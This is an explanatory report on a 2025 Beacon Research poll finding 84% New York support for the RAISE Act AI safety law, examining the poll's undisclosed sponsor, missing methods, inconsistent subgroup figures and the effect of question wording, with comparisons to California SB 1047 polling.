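# New York Voters and the RAISE Act: the 2025 Poll and the AI Policy Institute

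## What the RAISE Act is, and who polled New Yorkers about it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. The law requires the largest developers to write safety and security protocols against severe risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a bioweapon or committing crimes on its own (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). When the bill passed the Senate on 12 June 2025, Gounardes compared a powerful AI model without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carnegie Endowment,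 2026).

Three days before the Senate vote, Shelter (2025) reported in *New Poll* that 84% of New York voters supported the bill and 8% opposed it. How much readers can trust that figure depends partly on who produced it and who paid for it.

### The pollster and the unnamed client

Matthew Shelter, who heads the polling firm Beacon Research, published the result on 9 June 2025 in Empire Report New York, an online outlet. He described the survey as the work of "my firm". Beacon interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May. Shelter used the article as much to argue for the bill as to report the survey, telling legislators that voters would reward them for passing it. The page is labeled "sponsored content" at the bottom but doesn't name a sponsor.

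That label doesn't show who paid Empire Report to carry the article or who paid Beacon to do the survey. One client could have paid for both, or Beacon could have paid for them itself, since polling firms sometimes run surveys for publicity. Shelter does not say, and no known document names a client.

According to the biographical note under the article, Shelter has worked in polling for more than 30 years, including long-standing work for the New York State Democratic Assembly Campaign Committee, which helps elect Democrats to the lower house of the legislature. The note credits his research with helping to elect Democratic majorities there and lists two large unions, SEIU and AFSCME, as partners. So Shelter was addressing, among others, politicians of the kind he had long worked for. This background does not identify the survey's client, and nothing in the note connects the committee or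 the unions with the survey.

The firm's name could cause confusion because Fox News runs its polls with a Democratic firm also called Beacon Research. Fox News (2019) explained that this firm had changed its name from Anderson Robbins Research that year, and Fox News Radio has introduced Chris Anderson, not Shelter, as the firm's president. It is unclear whether the two Beacons are the same company, but this matters little here because the Fox polls use a different method. Fox News (2026) describes drawing people at random from a national list of registered voters and interviewing about three-quarters of them by telephone, with the rest answering online after a text message. Shelter mentions no such list, so the Fox polls' credentials do not apply to his poll.

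### The AI Policy Institute

Readers who follow polling on AI might attribute the 84% figure to a different group, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that surveys the public and advocates regulation of extreme AI risks. Daniel Colson founded AIPI, which launched in August 2023 with a national survey by YouGov. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, AIPI said that AI policy lacked an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill the gap. It also spoke of channelling Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

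AIPI's publicity firm, Slingshot, writes in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* that it pitched the polls to widely read publications as exclusives, and that the coverage created "a permission structure for policymakers" to push for regulation. AIPI now calls itself an independent research organization. Colson separately founded and runs the AI Policy Network, which does advocacy and lobbying.

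The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) often polls on measures that lawmakers are still debating. Its December 2023 *Poll* asked Americans about the European Union's AI Act, and 48% supported its passage while 13% did not. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* asked about a California bill that resembles the RAISE Act. More recently, AIPI has polled on three bills before Congress about the security of AI chips.

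As of 2 December 2026, the list of releases on the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) website included no survey of New York voters and nothing on the RAISE Act. The list may be incomplete, but no AIPI survey of New Yorkers on the bill is known, and nothing connects AIPI with Beacon's survey. The 84% figure comes from Beacon's survey, whose client is unknown. That survey resembles AIPI's polls in subject and in its lopsided results, but the resemblance isn't evidence of who paid for it.

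### Some terms of polling

A pollster starts with a population, here New York's registered voters, and a sampling frame, the list or pool from which respondents come. If everyone on the frame has a known chance of selection, the sample is random, and its margin of sampling error follows from probability theory. At the usual 95% confidence level the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of interviews. The margin is widest when p is one half. For the 1,003 voters whom Fox News polled by telephone in October 2019, the formula gives 3.1 percentage points, and Fox published a margin of 3.

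Many online surveys instead use opt-in panels, pools of people who signed up to answer questionnaires. These people weren't chosen at random, so the formula no longer has a sound basis. Tower-Richardi (2017), in *New Offering*, a post for Anderson Robbins Research, warned of the "self-selection bias inherent to online research" and advised clients to use online samples to supplement telephone polls, not to replace them. The firm was selling telephone polls at the time, but the statistical point stands. For panel surveys, pollsters often report a credibility interval in place of a margin of error. This range comes from a statistical model and is only as sound as the model's assumptions, above all that panel members resemble other voters of the same age, race, party and so on.

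Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. If young voters make up a smaller share of the respondents than of the electorate, each young respondent counts for more than one. The Siena Research Institute reports in *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* that it weighted by age, region, race and ethnicity, gender, and party registration.

Weighting can make a poll less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase a result's variance over that of a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows with its square root. Death with Dignity's *New York State Polling Collaboration on Medical Aid in Dying* (2024) gives a margin of 3.9 points for 1,011 online respondents, where the formula for a simple random sample would give 3.1. If weighting explains the whole gap, the design effect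 is about 1.6, and the 1,011 interviews are roughly as precise as 630 from a simple random sample.

A topline is the overall result of a question, ideally printed with the question's exact wording. A crosstab breaks that result down by group, such as party or region. Acquiescence is the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Tower-Richardi quotes the survey specialist David Harris as saying that "people have more trouble disagreeing than agreeing".

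### What Beacon disclosed

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, runs a Transparency Initiative whose members agree to disclose how they made each poll. Emerson College Polling's *Checklist for AAPOR TI* (2022) is a completed form for a New York survey, and it lists Emerson College and the broadcaster Nexstar Media under sponsorship and funding. The form also calls for the exact wording of every reported question and of any earlier question that might have influenced the answers. The table below compares Shelter's article with the main items. The last item is full results, which many pollsters post as good practice.

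| Item | What Shelter published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducted the poll | Beacon Research | Present |
| Who sponsored and funded it | "Sponsored content", no name | Missing |
| Exact question wording | A description of the bill, not the question | Missing |
| Population | Registered voters in New York | Present |
| Dates | 15–20 May 2025 | Present |
| Sample size | 1,002 | Present |
| Sample source | "Online interviews" | Missing |
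| Weighting | Nothing | Missing |
| Precision | Credibility interval of ±3.5 points, model not described | Partly present |
| Full toplines and crosstabs | Selected percentages in the text | Missing |

The phrase "online interviews" doesn't specify how the pollster recruited respondents. Some of the Fox respondents also answer online, but they come from a random draw of registered voters. The credibility interval suggests that Beacon used an opt-in panel, since pollsters mostly use the term for such panels, but it doesn't confirm this.

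The missing question wording is probably the most serious gap. A question that describes a bill only by its benefits could shift a result by far more than the few points that a weighting error might. Shelter's article explains in approving terms what the bill would do, but a reader cannot tell whether respondents saw that description, a more neutral one, or hardly any.

Despite the missing items, Beacon may have weighted carefully and asked a fair question. But other polls show that fuller disclosure was possible, even for groups with a stake in the answer. Tech:NYC, a trade group, put its own name on *New Poll* (2024), which appeared in the same outlet a year earlier and reported that 67% of voters backed a state AI computing centre. The Death with Dignity poll, which also concerned a bill then before the New York legislature, names both groups that commissioned it and prints the question.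 In Massachusetts, where lawmakers were considering AI safety legislation in 2026, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* came with toplines, crosstabs and slides.

### Selective publication

An advocacy poll is a survey paid for or published by a party that wants a particular policy outcome. Whoever the client was, this survey fits that definition because Shelter published it in an article urging the bill's passage. The standard worry about such polls is that the public sees only those with favorable results, because a client who pays for a private survey can usually decide whether to release it.

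Political professionals take this for granted. When the Democrats' congressional campaign committee released a poll showing its own side was weak before a special election in New York's 11th district, Ellis Insight called the release unusual and looked for a tactical motive, such as lowering expectations. Beacon's published work also fits the worry, though two cases prove little. In 2026, amNY's *86% of voters back Hochul plan to cut car insurance rates* reported another lopsided Beacon result on a proposal pending in Albany. The article quotes a group pressing for the change but leaves out who paid for the poll.

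Publishing only the most favorable of several identical polls cannot turn an even split among voters into a figure like 84%. If voters are evenly split and a client publishes the best of five random polls of 1,000 people, the figure will be about 2 points too high on average. With twenty polls, it will be about 3 points too high. Choosing among questions can distort the result more. A client can try several descriptions of a bill and publish the one that scores best, or ask about the arguments on both sides and report only the answers given before the opponents' case. Shelter's article does not give the number of questions Beacon asked, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened.

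A sponsor's interest does not by itself make a result wrong. Campaigners need accurate numbers to plan with, and pollsters have reputations to protect. Some advocacy groups also hire a pollster with no stake in the outcome and accept the results. City & State (2025) reported on a Siena College survey commissioned by two groups campaigning for higher taxes on the rich. It found 62% support for raising the corporate tax rate, but one of the tax proposals got less support, and that result also became public. Readers could judge that poll by its methods and set aside the sponsors' motives, but they cannot yet do the same with Beacon's poll because most of its methods are missing.

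Outside surveys offer little help in testing this interested party's poll. The Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), released on 1 July, found strong support for a different AI bill that the legislature had just passed, about state agencies disclosing their use of AI. Outside polling bears on only one of Shelter's claims, that Governor Hochul's job approval had "jumped" to 54%, with 41% disapproving. He gave no earlier figure for comparison. On 20 May, the day Beacon finished interviewing, Siena's *Hochul Favorability, Job Approval Ratings Little Changed* (2025) reported almost no movement over the previous month, with 44% of registered voters viewing her favourably and 46% unfavourably. Favourability and job approval are different questions, so the two levels need not match, but the jump is harder to reconcile with Siena's finding unless Shelter was measuring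 from a much earlier date.

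## The reported results and what the sample can support

Beacon found that 84% of its 1,002 respondents supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it, leaving 8% with no stated view. Shelter also reported that 60% thought the bill would make families safer and 9% thought it wouldn't. So at least roughly a quarter of the sample backed the bill without saying it would make families safer.

Shelter broke down support by party, race and region but did not say how many people were in each group. Outside figures give a rough idea of the group sizes. The State Board of Elections counted voters by party and county in February 2025, in a table posted on Warren County's website. For race, Marist Poll's *How the Survey was Conducted* (2025) describes the registered voters in an April survey of the state as 60% white, 13% Black, 15% Latino and 12% other. The last two columns below assume that Beacon's sample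 had the same make-up, with Nassau, Suffolk, Westchester and Rockland counties as the suburbs.

| Group | Support | Likely number of interviews | Range from random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 84% | 1,002 (published) | 81–87% |
| Democrats | 87% | 476 | 84–90% |
| Republicans | 82% | 230 | 76–88% |
| Unaffiliated | 71% | 251 | 65–77% |
| White | 90% | 601 | 87–93% |
| Black | 97% | 130 | 92–99% |
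| Hispanic | 79% | 150 | 72–86% |
| New York City | 87% | 383 | 83–91% |
| Suburbs | 82% | 238 | 76–88% |
| Upstate | 83% | 381 | 79–87% |

### Random error

A simple random sample of 1,002 people has a margin of error of ±3.1 points. Shelter gives a credibility interval of ±3.5 points. If Beacon widened the interval only to allow for weighting, the design effect is (3.5 / 3.1)², or about 1.28, and the poll is as precise as a simple random sample of about 780 people.

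That is a low design effect for a New York poll. Marist Poll reports 1.52 for its April survey, and the Siena Research Institute's margin of 4.3 points for the 805 voters it polled in May implies about 1.55. Beacon may have filled quotas for age, sex or region during the interviews, leaving less for the weights to correct, or it may have used a standard formula that ignores the actual weights. With Marist's design effect, Beacon's interval would be only slightly wider, at about ±3.8 points.

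The ±3.5 applies to a result near 50%. At 84% the same calculation gives ±2.6 points.

Results for subgroups are much less certain. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives the example of a poll of 1,000 adults in which the 200 Hispanic respondents have a margin of error of 6.9 points. Beacon probably interviewed about 130 Black voters. A group that size has a margin of 8.6 points in a simple random sample and 9.7 points with Beacon's implied design effect, nearly three times the interval that Shelter printed. The table's range for Black voters is narrower because their support was close to 100%, which leaves little room for error on the upper side.

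Several of the differences between groups are therefore too small to interpret. The five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could easily be due to chance, and so could the regional differences, which fits Shelter's remark that geography hardly mattered. The 16-point gap between Democrats and unaffiliated voters is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

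These ranges treat the sample as random. If Beacon used an opt-in panel, its credibility interval is only as sound as the model behind it. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) warns that such models are not easy to validate. *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer's talk at the association's 2026 conference, quotes its current code, which permits such measures for non-random samples only with a detailed account of the model and how the pollster validated it. Shelter gives no such account.

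The errors can be larger than the interval suggests. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels, all asked the same questions, with 28 benchmarks from government data. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 points on average and the random panels by 2.6. On the 25 benchmarks available for smaller groups, the average opt-in error was 6.4 points for all adults but 10.8 for Hispanic adults and 11.2 for people under 30.

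Much of this error seems to come from bogus respondents, people who rush through surveys for the reward and tend to answer "yes" to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. Among people in the opt-in samples who said they were Hispanic, the share was 19%.

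Online opt-in polls still have bogus respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with four trap questions, including whether they had ever visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had, and 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Removing the respondents who failed nearly eliminated the indiscriminate "yes" answers.

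Matching respondents to official voter records made matters worse, because about half the respondents declined to give a name and address, and most of those who declined were answering honestly. Shelter does not address whether Beacon confirmed that its respondents were registered, but bogus answers could have remained even if Beacon did.

If 18% of Beacon's respondents were bogus and all of them chose "support", support among the remaining 82% would be about 80%, compared with the reported 84%. Automated responses could inflate the figure in the same way, possibly by more. Langer cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of responses across several panels, and in 41% of responses in one. If 41% of Beacon's responses were automated and all favorable, support among real voters would still be about 73%. Real voters would be evenly split only if about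 two-thirds of the sample were bogus or automated responses, all in favor.

So bogus answers alone could not have created the majority. Panel members may also differ from other voters in ways that weighting misses, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. The Pew benchmarks mostly concern facts about people's lives. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of survey methods, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that opt-in polls can match random ones on a broad question put to all adults, such as approval of the president. But Langer lists studies that found opt-in samples less accurate on political attitudes too. If the poll overstated support by six points, about the average error Pew found, actual support would be 78%.

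The group results are more vulnerable to bogus responses. If 19% of Beacon's Hispanic respondents were bogus and all chose "support", support among the genuine respondents would be 74% rather than 79%. But Hispanic support was the lowest of the three racial groups Shelter reported, and indiscriminate agreement alone would not produce that pattern.

### Whether the group figures add up

A poll's overall result must equal the average of its group results, weighted by each group's share of the sample. Sampling error can't explain a mismatch, because both sets of figures come from the same people. Shelter published neither this check nor the group shares, so the calculations below are independent of Beacon and use the official enrollment figures and Marist's figures for race.

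The regional figures pass. New York City had 38.2% of active registered voters in February 2025, the suburbs 23.8% and upstate 38.0%:

0.382 × 87 + 0.238 × 82 + 0.380 × 83 = 84.3

The party figures do not. Democrats made up 47.5% of active voters, Republicans 22.9% and voters enrolled in no party 25.1%. The other 4.5% belonged to smaller parties, for which Shelter gives no result:

0.475 × 87 + 0.229 × 82 + 0.251 × 71 = 77.9

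If every member of a smaller party supported the bill, the total would be 82.4%, or at most 82.9% after allowing for rounding. A published figure of 84% requires an unrounded total of at least 83.5%. If smaller-party members supported the bill at about the same rate as everyone else, the total would be closer to 82% than to 84%.

The method works on a poll with published details. In Siena's May survey, 70% of Democrats, 24% of Republicans and 38% of independents and others approved of Governor Hochul's performance (Siena College Research Institute, 2025). Combined in the official proportions, these figures give 50.0%, which matches Siena's published total of 50%. The match is helped by Siena's weighting of its sample to party enrollment, which Beacon may not have done.

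There are several innocent explanations for Beacon's mismatch:

- Beacon may have asked people which party they identified with. Many voters enrolled in no party lean towards one, and counting them as Democrats or Republicans would shrink the unaffiliated group. That group would have to be about 13% of the sample or less for the published figures to average 84%, assuming that Democrats still outnumbered Republicans two to one.
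- The overall figure may be weighted and the group figures unweighted, in which case they need not agree.
- The 71% may be a misprint. With 81% in its place, the total comes to 84.2%.

Too many Democrats in the sample would not be enough to explain the reported support unless the share of unaffiliated voters was also smaller. A sample of three-quarters Democrats, one-quarter unaffiliated voters and no Republicans would still show only 83% support.

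The figures by race have the opposite problem, because they are too high for the total. Weighted in Marist's proportions, White, Black and Hispanic voters contribute 78.5 points to it. The remaining 12% of voters must supply the other 5.5, so only about 46% of them supported the bill, though rounding allows anything from about 38% to 54%. Most of these voters are probably Asian American, since the Asian American Federation's *Civic Engagement* puts Asian Americans at 10.2% of the state's voting-age citizens in 2024.

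Support of 46% is possible, but it would be remarkably low, since support was at least 79% in every other racial group. This group, one-eighth of the electorate, would account for about 40% of the people who did not support the bill. Shelter wrote that AI safety "unites voters across race, region, and party" and did not mention an exception.

A different racial mix in the sample could not plausibly explain this. If the remaining voters were as favorable as Hispanic voters, the two groups together would have to make up about three-fifths of the sample, compared with 27% in Marist's survey. A misprint or unweighted group figures again seem more likely, and Beacon's crosstabs would settle the question. Without them, the group figures are a poor basis for claims about particular voters, such as that unaffiliated New Yorkers support the bill less than Republicans do. The overall result is less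 affected, because the party figures, taken at face value, still imply about 82% support, a very large majority.

### Governor Hochul's approval

Beacon also asked about Hochul's performance, which other pollsters measure regularly. Siena College Research Institute finished its May survey on the day Beacon began interviewing, and its *Early Look at 2026* reports another poll from late June. The table also includes Marist Poll's April result.

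| Poll of registered voters | Interview dates, 2025 | Sample | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist | 3–9 April | 1,116 | 40% | 47% |
| Siena | 12–15 May | 805 | 50% | 46% |
| Beacon | 15–20 May | 1,002 | 54% | 41% |
| Siena | 23–26 June | 800 | 50% | 45% |

Beacon's approval figure is four points above Siena's from May. If both samples were random, the margin of error for the difference would be √(3.5² + 4.3²), or about 5.5 points, so chance could explain the gap. Pollsters with published methods can differ by more than this. In April, Siena had Hochul at 48%, eight points higher than Marist did.

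The Siena Research Institute found that her approval rose steadily, from 44% in February to 46% in March, 48% in April and 50% in May, rather than in the "jump" that Shelter described. The increase looks more like a jump when measured from September 2024, when only 39% approved, but that survey covered likely voters, a narrower group.

Shelter credited the rise to Democrats, 70% of whom approved of Hochul in his survey. But Siena College Research Institute also found 70% approval among Democrats in May, so their approval rate can't explain Beacon's higher total. If Democrats were 47.5% of Beacon's sample, about 39% of other voters approved of her, compared with 32% in Siena's. Alternatively, Beacon's sample may have contained more Democrats. If other voters approved at Siena's rate of 32%, Democrats would need to be about 58% of the sample to produce 54% approval.

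Such a surplus would not be unusual for an opt-in panel. Mercer's national sample showed a tie between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. When he removed suspect respondents, Harris led by three to seven points, though Trump had won the popular vote. The surplus could also arise without any recruitment bias, if Beacon counted unaffiliated voters who lean Democratic as Democrats.

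Such a surplus would have little effect on the RAISE Act result. Democrats and Republicans answered so similarly that replacing Republicans with Democrats in a tenth of the sample would raise overall support by only half a percentage point. Replacing the same number of unaffiliated voters with Democrats would raise it by 1.6 points.

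## How the wording of the question affects the answer

No questionnaire, topline document or memo from Beacon's survey appears to be public, so the exact question is unknown. Shelter gave only his own account of the bill. He said it would require companies developing the most advanced AI systems to test them before release for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid or automated crime, and to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the Attorney General if the tests found serious threats.

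This text closely resembles one that pollsters had used a year earlier for SB 1047, a California safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% supported a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems before release, add reasonable safeguards against dangers such as a power-grid shutdown, and face action by the Attorney General if they didn't. In YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% of registered voters nationwide supported SB 1047 and 12% opposed it after seeing almost the same text.

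Beacon may have adapted this text for New York, or Shelter may have borrowed campaigners' language when he wrote the article.

### How a question can shift the result

The California text lists the disasters that the bill was meant to prevent and none of its possible costs, so a respondent who knows nothing else about the bill has little reason to oppose it. The choice of which features to mention also affects the answer, even when the question includes no arguments. In the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 74% supported requiring safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, and 5% opposed it. Only 53% of the same respondents supported a new state office to oversee compliance, and 13% opposed it. Both were parts of SB 1047, so a pollster could have accurately described the bill as either a safety measure or new bureaucracy.

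A description has more influence when people haven't heard of the bill. In that survey, after reading a description of SB 1047 and arguments from both sides, 59% supported it and 22% were unsure. Later in the questionnaire, only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, and 38% were unsure. Some people apparently liked the bill as described but weren't ready to tell a politician to pass it. Shelter does not report how many New Yorkers had heard of the RAISE Act before Beacon asked about it.

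Acquiescence is a bigger problem when a pollster asks whether people agree with a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a national poll, between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI. Support for federal oversight, which the institute measured with forced choices and support-or-oppose questions, ranged from 59% to 78%. Acquiescence could explain part of the gap, but the statements were also easier to accept; one called for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

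Offering "oppose" as an option reduces acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is put to you, but doesn't eliminate it. The YouGov poll gives a little evidence about what undecided people do. On the first question, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% chose "not sure". The second question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign" and 20% "reject". Support was two points higher than on the first question, and opposition was eight points higher. If undecided people mostly acquiesced, support should have gained more than opposition.

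### The California polls on SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute polled on SB 1047 several times in the summer of 2024. In its July question, the institute described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It then presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' argument that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small developers. The result was 59% in favor and 20% against. In early August the institute reported 65% support and 25% opposition for the bill "as currently written". The company Anthropic was seeking changes at the time, and only 23% of voters wanted a less strict bill.

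A few days later, another pollster found the opposite. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported 28% support, 46% opposition and 26% neutral among 1,005 likely voters. His firm, Bold Decision, told respondents that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The question added that some people thought such rules would drive investment and jobs out of the state, and it included no argument for the bill. Just before this question, respondents had read an estimate that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs within five years.

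Rosenblatt's memo names no client, but the magazine The American Prospect identified the California Chamber of Commerce as the business group behind the poll. The Chamber defended the question by saying its language came from the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The reference to small startups was especially misleading, given the $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also lists which developers the bill covers among the points that opponents misrepresented.

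The supporters' polls had interested sponsors too. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the David Binder poll. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, paid for the YouGov survey and announced it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80% in the headline came from the question without a "not sure" option.

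In September, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new poll questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI and opposed the bill. The AI Policy Institute's announcement, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, says the collaboration followed criticism of earlier polls showing wide support, but does not name the critics. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from supporters, presents the joint poll as a response to the opponents' biased poll, and both explanations could be true.

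The first question mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and ended with the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Among 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was no lower than July's 59%, even though a critic had helped write the opposing case. This counts against the idea that AIPI got its earlier majority by making the opponents' arguments sound weak.

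Support was lower on the questions that followed:

- With fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, who now also argued that laws should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government.
- When the question named people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.
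- On who should regulate, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act.

Party loyalty may have influenced answers to the question that included names. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill on the first question, but only 50% sided with its supporters when Pelosi was listed among the critics. The drop among Republicans was smaller, from 53% to 47%.

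The last result also shows how much the answer depends on the alternative offered. Rosenblatt asked whether AI policy was best addressed at the federal or state level, without mentioning that Congress might do nothing, and 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. His respondents had also just read the hostile description of SB 1047.

The table compares the main support questions.

| Poll, 2024 | Respondents | Case presented | Support | Oppose |
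|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters, California | Favorable only | 77% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters, California | Unfavorable only | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September | 1,136 registered voters, national | Favorable only | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters, California | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

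The pattern fits what one would expect from the wording, but these polls are not a controlled test of it. In a controlled test, a pollster would randomly assign each version of the question to part of the same sample at the same time. These polls reached different people over four months, while legislators amended the bill and both sides campaigned.

Support for three provisions rose between July and early August, although the AI Policy Institute described them in much the same terms in both months. Support rose from 74% to 83% for required safety measures, from 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown and from 70% to 80% for liability. These increases are too large for sampling error alone to explain, so differences in who answered, or a real change of opinion, probably played a part.

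The same people answered every question in the joint poll, so differences between its results do not come from differences between samples. But supporting a bill, agreeing with an argument and siding with a list of public figures are different things, and earlier questions can affect later answers. The fall from 62% to 54% therefore does not show that fuller arguments reduced support for the bill by eight points.

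Even so, the California results are a useful guide to Beacon's. A purely favorable description produced support in the high 70s, close to Beacon's 84%, while the two questions with both sides' arguments produced about 60%. If Beacon's question was purely favorable and New Yorkers resemble Californians, a balanced question would probably have produced support in the 60s, still a clear majority, with well over 8% opposed. Of the five questions, only the hostile one produced more opposition than support.

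### Questions asked in 2026

Forced-choice questions avoid one weakness of support-or-oppose questions by making respondents compare a policy with an alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters nationwide to choose between policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

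When a question asks people to choose between options, the alternative matters as much as the description does in other questions. AIPI's "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on users, which is a hard position to defend. In the survey's clearest example, 57% wanted to ban a local data center when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards, although the wording of the ban was identical. A support-or-oppose question about the RAISE Act alone can't show whether New Yorkers would have preferred a weaker bill, a stricter one or a federal law.

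The closest recent counterpart to Beacon's survey is a MassINC Polling Group poll of 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts, conducted between 23 June and 1 July 2026. In that poll, 75% supported a package of safety rules then before state legislators, and 13% opposed it. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, sponsored the poll. MassINC drew its sample from the state's voter file and contacted people by telephone, text message and online, so the large majority doesn't depend on an opt-in panel. Each of nine specific provisions got at least 77% support. On another question, 59% wanted government to oversee companies whose models create serious risks, while 23% wanted the companies to be responsible without government interference.

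In March 2026, the Siena Research Institute asked New York residents a broader question about whether the advantages of AI "in all aspects of life" outweigh its disadvantages or the disadvantages are too great (Siena Research Institute, 2026). Of 810 residents, 43% said the disadvantages were too great, 37% said the advantages outweighed them and 19% did not know.

The question that produced that near-even split did not mention regulation, so the result can be consistent with 84% support for an AI safety law. Someone can find AI useful on balance and still want developers to guard against rare disasters. In July 2024, for example, the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of Californian tech workers supported SB 1047, compared with 59% of all voters.

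If both New York figures are right, many people who like AI must also support the law. Even if everyone in Siena's survey who was negative or undecided about AI supported the RAISE Act, reaching 84% overall would still require support from about three-fifths of those who saw more advantages.

The results for particular groups also suggest that attitudes toward AI are separate from support for the bill. Republicans in the Siena Research Institute survey were positive about AI by 46% to 31%, yet 82% of Republicans in Beacon's survey supported the bill. Independents and members of smaller parties were the most negative about AI in Siena's survey, by 49% to 29%, while unaffiliated voters were the least supportive of the bill in Beacon's. The inconsistencies in Beacon's group figures make this comparison tentative.

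The wording also affects how negative the public seems. MassINC Polling Group asked whether people were more concerned about the damage AI could cause or more excited about its benefits; 65% said concerned and 16% said excited. People who expect AI to do more good than harm can still choose "concerned".

### Whether voters would reward the bill's supporters

Shelter based his promise of rewards for legislators on a separate finding that 64% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, while 4% said less likely. Questions of this type are common, but they predict votes poorly.

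In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) argue that when a poll asks whether something makes people more or less likely to support a candidate, they often state their opinion rather than report a change in it. Before a 2017 Senate election in Alabama, 29% of voters in one poll said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, a New Yorker who likes the RAISE Act may choose "more likely" to express approval, even if the bill would never affect their vote.

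The researchers tested this with experiments. In one, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it had no effect. Other respondents read a profile that randomly included or omitted the accusation, then rated how likely they were to support him. Among Democrats, the accusation made almost no difference, presumably because few would have voted for him anyway. Among Republicans, it lowered support by two points on a seven-point scale.

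The direct question had therefore pointed to the wrong party. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered it in that example, but direct questions got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons with randomized results. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper, does not change that count.

The available answers matter too. When the AI Policy Institute asked Californians in July 2024 whether they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, 38% said more likely, 16% said less likely, and 47% chose "it wouldn't make a difference." Shelter does not say whether Beacon offered a similar option. AIPI had also first asked people for their view of the bill, and Graham and Coppock found that doing so reduced the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points.

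Beacon's question also leaves out other factors that decide elections, such as the candidates' parties and their positions on housing, crime or taxes. The AI Policy Institute, which has an interest in making AI regulation look politically rewarding, acknowledged in 2024 that AI was less salient to voters than other topics.

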